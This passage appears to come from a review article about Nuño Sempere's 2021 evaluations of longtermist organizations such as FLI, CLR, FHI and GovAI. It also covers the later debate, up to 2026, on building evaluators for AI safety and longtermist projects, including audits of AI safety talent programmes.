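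Steve Byrnes described such a case in the comments. When he began posting in 2019, he had a full-time job, young children and no obviously relevant credentials, and the feedback he got helped him move into full-time work on AI safety. He wrote that he had "no idea" how he would have got into the field without LessWrong. One person's story isn't enough to set the exchange rate, but it is direct evidence on the other assumption, because it suggests that at least some of the research would not have existed without the site.

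### FLI

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), near Boston, is both a campaigning group and a funder. Its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype. By June 2021, it had organized a well-known conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California and had just announced a $25 million grant programme funded by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

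Sempere looked at one example of FLI's policy work, the campaign to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. FLI also saw the campaign as practice for preventing an AI arms race. A film it had released about swarms of killer drones had reached a million views on YouTube, but no ban seemed likely. Sempere cited a 2018 talk in which Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, said that important people in international security had received the film badly. Baum thought this had made it harder for the campaigners to reach them.

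Sempere could not work out how large the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was. Its core team grew from seven to nine people while he was writing, and five of the nine listed other jobs. He expected that progress on all five of its subjects, which included AI, nuclear weapons and climate change, would take more people. Colleagues told him that FLI was less an organization than "a hat which sometimes people wear". He ended up uncertain about the value of its policy work and whether it meant to continue.

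This verdict covered one campaign, and treaties can take decades, so the lack of a ban by 2021 shows little. FLI's conferences and grants may have mattered more. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, calls FLI's 2015 Puerto Rico and 2017 Asilomar meetings influential and records that researchers at his own institute received $1.8 million from FLI's first round of grants. Sempere mentioned Asilomar and FLI's role as a funder but did not try to assess either.

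### CLR

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) works to prevent futures with suffering on an astronomical scale. Many of its supporters hold suffering-focused ethics, which gives special weight to reducing suffering. Sempere said he was confused about CLR and put it in his appendix. He suspected that evaluating it fairly required a deep understanding of its research, which he did not have.

CLR's main agenda was about conflict and cooperation between advanced AI systems, and Sempere was not enthusiastic about it. The agenda had drawn few comments on the Alignment Forum, and a post there argued that plenty of researchers already worked on training several AI systems together, one of the areas CLR planned to enter. He had enjoyed an earlier article on the danger of malevolent leaders but doubted that anyone could act on it, since politicians were unlikely to accept tests for psychopathy. He thought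 this might become possible after a scandal like Watergate. A commenter, MichaelStJules, suggested using ballot initiatives, and publishing the test results without requiring politicians to pass.

CLR expected to spend $1.83 million in 2021 on 13.7 full-time equivalents, and Sempere praised it for being so open about this. Commenters on his draft found the budget surprisingly large compared with that of 80,000 Hours, but CLR's budget per person was lower, at about $134,000 against $158,000. Sempere also gave CLR credit for training young researchers and for Kokotajlo's work on when advanced AI might arrive, which was outside its main agenda.

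Michael Aird, who had spent three months at CLR as a research fellow and was not suffering-focused, answered most of Sempere's questions. He thought nearly all the research he had seen there would be useful to other longtermists if it was useful at all. He thought that much of the AI work might also reduce extinction risk, and that almost everyone agrees vast suffering would be terrible. He would seriously consider giving to CLR if it had room for more funding, which he had not checked.

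Aird also rejected Sempere's impression that CLR was "fairly disconnected" from other longtermist groups. He named several people who had moved between CLR and those groups, including Max Daniel, who went from CLR to the Future of Humanity Institute, and Jonas Vollmer, who left to run EA Funds. These moves show that CLR's people were well connected, but not that other groups used its research. Sempere's better evidence on that point was the thin response to CLR's agenda.

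Another former fellow called the fellowship probably the best career decision they had made, and attributed 60 to 70% of the benefit to the people they met. Ozzie Gooen welcomed these accounts but pointed out that anyone with a bad experience would probably keep quiet. Aird agreed, though he thought current staff, including several fellows from his group, might also stay silent to avoid looking defensive.

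### FHI and GovAI

Sempere wrote that his evaluation of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) "arguably shouldn't exist". Nick Bostrom had founded FHI at Oxford in 2005, and it had grown into several teams with different aims. It published no annual review, and the last quarterly report on its news page covered early 2020. Sempere already strongly believed that FHI's researchers were committed and thoughtful, and browsing their work hardly changed his view. He still thought highly of FHI but admitted relying on its status, which he called a lagging indicator of quality.

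The exception was GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI. Sempere thought it was doing particularly valuable work. He cited its annual report, Larks's favourable comments on some of its papers and a forum post that explained its theory of impact "with extreme clarity". Much of this is evidence that GovAI explained its work well, and FHI's other teams may have done equally good work but written worse reports about it.

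Sempere knew too little biology to judge the papers by FHI's biosecurity team, but he was surprised by how small the team was and thought failing to expand it might be a mistake. David Manheim, who worked with the team as a contractor, replied that it was larger than the website showed. He said it worked with summer fellows and Oxford doctoral students whom FHI did not officially employ, shared people with other organizations, and had recently brought in others who were not yet listed. Manheim agreed that FHI should publish an explicit theory of impact and use it to evaluate itself. He said staff had discussed this, but it would take a lot of work and had not been a priority.

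Sempere believed that FHI was still expanding, but Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising since 2020, according to Sandberg, who worked at FHI. FHI had reached about 40 staff just before the pandemic and then lost its lead researchers and many junior ones. The freeze may also explain why the biosecurity team relied so much on people FHI did not employ.

It also affects Sempere's advice to donors. He thought FHI had enough money, but that it might be a good place to give if he was wrong about that, or if Open Philanthropy was reluctant to provide too much of any group's budget. Yet a large part of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2018 stayed unspent, because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later stopped them. More money would not have solved this. Sempere did ask whether operations would hold FHI back, but left the question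 unanswered. Sandberg recalls that staff joked about a unit called the Oxford, equal to the 308 emails it once took to get a small grant paid into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to its farewell statement. Sandberg blamed a poor fit with Oxford's administrative culture. In comments reproduced in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, he compared the university to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole". This is the institute's own account. If it is right, the closure is little evidence about the quality of the research, but it does show that status is a weak guide, since FHI's reputation was still high in 2021, more than a year after it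 had begun to lose the ability to hire.

GovAI left Oxford in 2021 to escape the same restrictions. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 its first full year as an independent organization, so it seems to have operated under another body after leaving Oxford. It ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, as many as FHI had at its peak, and spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as in 2024. One of its researchers helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a vice-chair.

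Growth on this scale fits Sempere's praise but does not prove him right. GovAI could have grown because interest in AI policy rose enormously after 2021, or because its funders, which include Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), shared his opinion. GovAI's figures on its former fellows are somewhat better evidence. About 60% have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. But the fellowships had 18,000 applications in 2025, and people selected from so many might well have found such jobs without GovAI.

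## The debate on its usefulness and later evaluations, 2021 to 2026

### Questions about the exercise

Two days after the post appeared, Michael Aird asked Sempere what it was for. He suggested it could guide small donations or large grants, help people decide where to work, give the organizations feedback, hold them to account, or show whether this kind of evaluation was feasible. Aird had noticed that Sempere rarely discussed whether an organization could use more money, which a guide for donors would normally cover. He also thought small donors needed a guide less in longtermism than elsewhere, because money was less scarce and the relevant information was more often private, which gave them more reason to donate through a fund run by specialists.

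Sempere answered that the post was mainly a test of the method, though he also wanted to show what QURI could do and to learn about the organizations himself. He had not set out to advise small donors or hold anyone to account. For larger grants, he saw the post as a sample of research that a funder could commission. He thought a better version, costing $5,000 to $10,000, could plausibly improve a $50,000 donation by more than 10 to 20%. A gain of only 10 to 20% would just cover the cost of the research, but the same research would be a much better deal for a donor with $1 million.

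Aird also answered Sempere's question about judging every group by the same criteria, such as leadership or the ability to identify talent. He preferred questions suited to each organization's plans and risks, but suggested grouping them under a few broad headings, such as how important and how neglected the problem was. That would have made gaps easier to see. For instance, Sempere asked whether CSET and the parliamentary group might do harm, but did not ask this about the Global Priorities Institute.

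Another commenter, Brian Tan, asked how long the evaluations had taken. Sempere guessed that the whole project took two weeks to a month, not full-time, which averages less than two working days per organization. He hadn't recorded the time he spent on each one, so readers can't tell how much work went into his harsh verdict on CSER.

Later in 2021, Ozzie Gooen wrote that the post had partly been a test of publishing negative information. He said some organizations had poor reputations among well-connected people, but newcomers did not hear about this and could easily go to work for them. The post did contain such criticism, including colleagues' doubts about ALLFED's competence. But Sempere did not give the reasons for those doubts, so neither ALLFED nor a job applicant could do much with them. Sempere was also reluctant to criticize very small groups. When a reader suggested the Center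 for Reducing Suffering, he said he would be more likely to review it if someone on its team asked, because he would almost be evaluating individuals.

Gooen's caution about the praise for CLR in the comments applies equally to the post's warm reception. In the long run, he hoped that forum users would routinely write evaluations, or that one or two small organizations would specialize in them, rather than QURI doing most of the work. He wanted these organizations to be independent of the large longtermist ones so that they would be less biased.

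### Two experiments in 2022

Sempere still had no common unit for comparing organizations, and in 2022 he tried to build one from other people's judgements. *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022) describes his first attempt. Six researchers, including Gooen, Misha Yagudin and Linch Zhang, each spent one to two hours comparing 15 documents, which ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two documents at a time, and they estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. The app selected the pairs so that nobody could rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

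Sempere gave the paper on variants of Goodhart's law a value of 1 and worked out the other values from chains of comparisons. If one chain put a document at 60 times the Goodhart paper's value, another put it at 20 times, and a direct comparison put it at 25 times, he took the geometric mean, (60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3), or about 31.

The researchers mostly agreed on the order of the documents but not on how much they differed in value. Fin Moorhouse's estimates spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, making the best document about 130,000 times as valuable as the worst. Gavin Leech's spanned 12.6 orders of magnitude, a ratio of about 4 trillion. The average span was 7.6, close to the seven orders of magnitude between a thoughtful comment and foundational research on Sempere's QARP scale.

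Individuals also contradicted themselves. Yagudin directly judged one document to be 33 times as valuable as another, but multiplying his comparisons through two intermediate documents gave 2 × 100 × 2, or 400 times. Leech took particular care to be consistent, but two ways of comparing the same pair of documents still gave ratios of 10 and 50,000.

Leech defended his wide range in the comments. He wrote that a short wiki entry has 100,000 times fewer readers than Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, concerns an issue 1,000 times less important and contains 1,000 times fewer new points. Multiplied together, these make a difference of 11 orders of magnitude, assuming that value is proportional to all three. Zhang doubted that he had useful intuitions. He thought the impact of research usually depended on a few specific events, such as a funder changing a decision, and that he would have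 to investigate each case before putting a number on it.

Sempere had hoped to treat the combined estimates as close to the truth and build forecasts on them. He now worried that averaging such numbers was "garbage in, garbage out". He guessed that funders' preferences were just as inconsistent, but he had not tested this.

Leech suggested that participants discuss their largest disagreements and then estimate again. Sempere tried this in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (September 2022). Four of the six participants had also taken part in March. They considered nine grants, including $1.145 million for AI safety research at Berkeley and $429,770 for the Oxford research on AI policy that became GovAI. He asked for the counterfactual value of each grant, so a good project that would have found other funding could still score low.

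The participants first used the app, which now accepted ranges. They then compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, and the reference grants with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In many cases, the 90% ranges that a participant gave for the same grant by the two methods did not overlap. About a month later, Sempere held an hour-long discussion and asked everyone to divide roughly 100 points among the grants.

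After the discussion, the participants' ranges for each grant mostly overlapped. For the Oxford grant, the widest range was 0.1 to 1,000, the narrowest was 48 to 90 and the lowest was −16 to 54, while the other three lay between 20 and 233. Overlap is a lenient test of agreement, because a range of 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with almost any positive estimate, and −16 to 54 overlaps with 48 to 90 only from 48 to 54. One participant thought the grant might have done harm, while another was confident that it accounted for about half or more of the total value of the nine grants.

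Sempere called the agreement a weak but positive sign of accuracy. The participants had talked for an hour and might have learned from each other or given way to social pressure. They had also all read a briefing that contained some of his own opinions, so they could easily have agreed on something false. He suggested asking a separate group to make estimates independently, which would be a much better test.

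The whole experiment took an estimated 20 to 40 hours, or about 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. Sempere guessed that effective altruist funders made 300 to 1,000 grants a year and calculated that evaluating them all would take between half and two full-time equivalents. That is a small staff, but he had chosen participants who already knew Open Philanthropy's grants because the research would otherwise have taken too long, and few people would know hundreds of small grants that well.

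### A worked example: GovAI

In the September post, Sempere recommended a slower method for important decisions, in which an evaluator estimates each step between the work and its effect. He illustrated it with GovAI, using quick guesses:

- a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can match people at most tasks) before 2030
- a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, if it happens by then
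- a 90% chance that DeepMind is the builder, if it happens in Britain
- a rise from 50% to 55% in the chance that it goes well, thanks to GovAI

The gain is 12% × 30% × 90% × 5 percentage points, or 0.162 points. Sempere reported 0.081 because he also multiplied by the initial 50%, which the 5-point rise already accounts for.

He then replaced the guesses with ranges of 1% to 30%, 10% to 50%, and 80% to 100%, and a range of 0.1 to 10 points for GovAI's effect. He reported a result of 0.52 points. But under his definition of the ranges, their averages are about 9%, 25%, 89% and 2.6 points, which multiply to 0.052 points. The printed result seems to have the decimal point in the wrong place. A few lines later, he used a third figure, 0.72, to calculate what the gain was worth, based on Zhang's estimate that longtermists should be prepared to pay $100 million to $1 billion to reduce existential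 risk by 0.01 points.

| Version | Gain (percentage points) | Worth at Zhang's price |
|---|---|---|
| Single guesses, as printed | 0.081 | $0.81 billion to $8.1 billion |
| Single guesses, without the extra 50% | 0.162 | $1.6 billion to $16 billion |
| Ranges, as printed | 0.52 | $5.2 billion to $52 billion |
| Ranges, recalculated | 0.052 | $0.52 billion to $5.2 billion |
| Figure used for the price | 0.72 | $7.2 billion to $72 billion |

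Even the lowest value is many times GovAI's budget, so the mistakes do not overturn Sempere's conclusion that GovAI looked like an outstanding opportunity. That conclusion depends more on the 5-point rise, which he based mostly on Allan Dafoe, who had led GovAI, now heading long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. Sempere could imagine a better estimate being below 0.5 points, and Dafoe might have reached DeepMind without GovAI. Eli Lifland, who had commented on a draft, found the estimate too optimistic and objected that it left out GovAI's training of new researchers, which he considered its main contribution.

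Still, readers can find these errors because Sempere wrote down every step. They had no comparable steps to check when a participant in the grants experiment gave GovAI 71 points out of 100.

### Why nobody had built a longtermist GiveWell

The field lost its best-known public guide when Larks stopped his review after the 2021 edition. When Eevee (2023) asked the forum *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, Larks explained that he had stopped because the review had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and he could not tell how many people it helped. Some donors had told him, sometimes years later, that it influenced them, but they generally could not say by how much. The review got plenty of upvotes, but so did posts that took far less effort.

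Gooen thought a few large funders supplied nearly all the money, so an evaluator would have few small donors to serve. For years these funders had been able to support almost everything that looked good. Few talented people wanted to start an evaluator, and he had not seen much interest in paying for one. He also thought that longtermists were too friendly with one another for candid criticism, and that they disagreed too much about AI to settle on standards. Sempere mostly agreed, and added that longtermists should have invested more in evaluation seven years earlier.

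Joel Becker had taken early steps towards setting up an evaluator and said that a lack of interest from funders had stopped him. But Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote that he would love to fund one if he thought the team would do it well, so money was not the only obstacle. Another commenter said that the lack of an evaluator was one reason they had not moved any of their donations to longtermist causes, which may partly explain why there were few donors.

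Larsen showed how an evaluator could begin, using "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance that AI destroys humanity. He gave a campaign for a law on training advanced AI a 4% chance of success and assumed the law would reduce the risk by 1 percentage point, so the campaign is worth 0.04 × 0.01, or 400 microdooms. For research, he supposed that 3,000 person-years had solved 1% of the alignment problem and that solving it was half of what humanity needed. A year of work by an average researcher is then worth 0.5 × 0.01 / 3,000, or about 1.7 microdooms. On these figures, the campaign is about 240 times as valuable as a year of research. But Larsen also wrote that a badly written law might raise the risk by 5 points, which would make the campaign's value minus 2,000 microdooms.

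He called both estimates terrible but thought ten hours' work on each could narrow them a lot. A commenter named CEvans doubted this, and feared that the final numbers would mislead donors who did not know how uncertain the numbers were. CEvans was also not sure what it meant for alignment to be half of what was needed. Nobody gets feedback on whether a project reduced the risk of extinction, so CEvans preferred to judge people's track records and reasoning, as grantmakers already did.

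Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pandemics, replied that people can test a project's earlier steps. His team, for example, can check how well it finds known viruses in genetic sequencing data. CEvans accepted that this helps compare similar projects, but pointed out that the value of detection still depends on guesses about future pandemics. An evaluator could therefore rank groups within a narrow field with some confidence, but Sempere could not have ranked his twelve organizations this way because they had little in common.

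### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

The funding situation that Gooen described had begun to change. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants in 2021, 2024 and 2025. He wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post* that he had found few good applicants in 2021, but that in 2024 there were more than twice as many and their quality was higher. Donors now had to choose among groups that could all use the money.

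Mowshowitz's second guide, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), covers far more organizations than Sempere did and is much more useful to a donor. Each entry gives the group's leader, how much more money it could use, and his confidence in it (high, medium or low). He doesn't rank the groups, but he names Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, as his top choice and discloses long-standing ties to it. Like Sempere, he had too little time for serious investigation and relied on rules of thumb, and he urges donors to trust their own views about what matters.

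Mowshowitz is less open about negative findings. If he thinks a group is a poor choice, or that his full opinion would not help it, he leaves it out without comment. He also removes any organization that asks to be removed. Readers therefore can't tell whether he thought a missing group was bad, had never heard of it, or had agreed to drop it. Sempere gave little argument for his verdict on CSER, but CSER could see it and reply.

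Other people have made similar attempts. Michael Dickens's *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) was his second yearly set of short reviews and focused on AI policy. *GiveWell for AI safety* describes its author's lessons from a week's work on the idea, some of which the crowdfunding platform Manifund planned to use. It lists Larks and Mowshowitz as the people who had reviewed the field organization by organization, and does not mention Sempere's post.

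Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, examines evaluators and grantmakers instead of individual charities, which avoids having to judge every project. In *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024), it reported errors and poorly justified inputs in some estimates by a global health fund run by Founders Pledge. It concluded that the fund had not robustly shown its grants to be ten times as cost-effective as giving poor people cash. Reviewers could check this because the fund had set the tenfold figure as its own standard, and few longtermist funders set a numerical standard.

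In 2023, Giving What We Can reviewed two funds that address catastrophic risks, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund of the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) made new reviews of them a priority, but both funds then closed. A new Transformative AI Fund took over much of the Long-Term Future Fund's work, but *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the old review could not be used to judge a new team. Giving What We Can approached eight evaluators for 2026 but could not complete as many reviews as it wanted.

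Longview Philanthropy said its strength was advising major donors and that running a public fund took too much of its attention. It referred its donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which it had not evaluated in depth. That fund had given money to the Emerging Challenges Fund.

Some of the clearest recent criticism concerns the courses and fellowships that prepare people for careers in AI safety. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, a professional evaluator new to the field, checked what 17 of them publish about their results. Such programmes had received at least $70 million.

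| Published information | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with people who did not take part | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind their claims | 2 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Measures of success chosen before a group began | 0 |
| Caveats beside the main figure | 2 |

Thomas-Walters used AI to find the figures and checked each one on the programme's website. The audit counts what programmes disclose, so anyone can repeat it, unlike Sempere's count of "aligned" researchers at CSER. The audit can't show whether the programmes work. It doesn't name the organizations that published contradictory figures, but it does name BlueDot Impact, which had raised $35 million and didn't define the "impactful roles" it claimed 25% of graduates found.

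MATS, a research fellowship, was among the most open programmes. In its survey of former fellows, which 46% answered, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thought such motivated people might well have entered the field anyway. Someone equally good might also have taken a graduate's job if the graduate had not, but none of the programmes had studied this.

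The proposed remedy is to compare people who barely got in with people who barely missed out, since the two groups should be similar. Programmes already have the application scores, and many careers are visible online. Most groups are small, with about 30 people in one programme and 12 to 16 in another, so several programmes would have to pool their data. One commenter objected that the comparison would miss the few outstanding participants who may account for most of a programme's value, because they never come close to rejection.

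Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times but never published the results. He thought an evaluator would need expertise in AI safety strategy, which was scarce. He supported the idea of a GiveWell for AI safety and said he would fund one if that were not an obvious conflict of interest. Another training organization, ML4Good, responded to the audit by publishing an assessment of its own impact it had previously used only in a funding application. It said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next intake.
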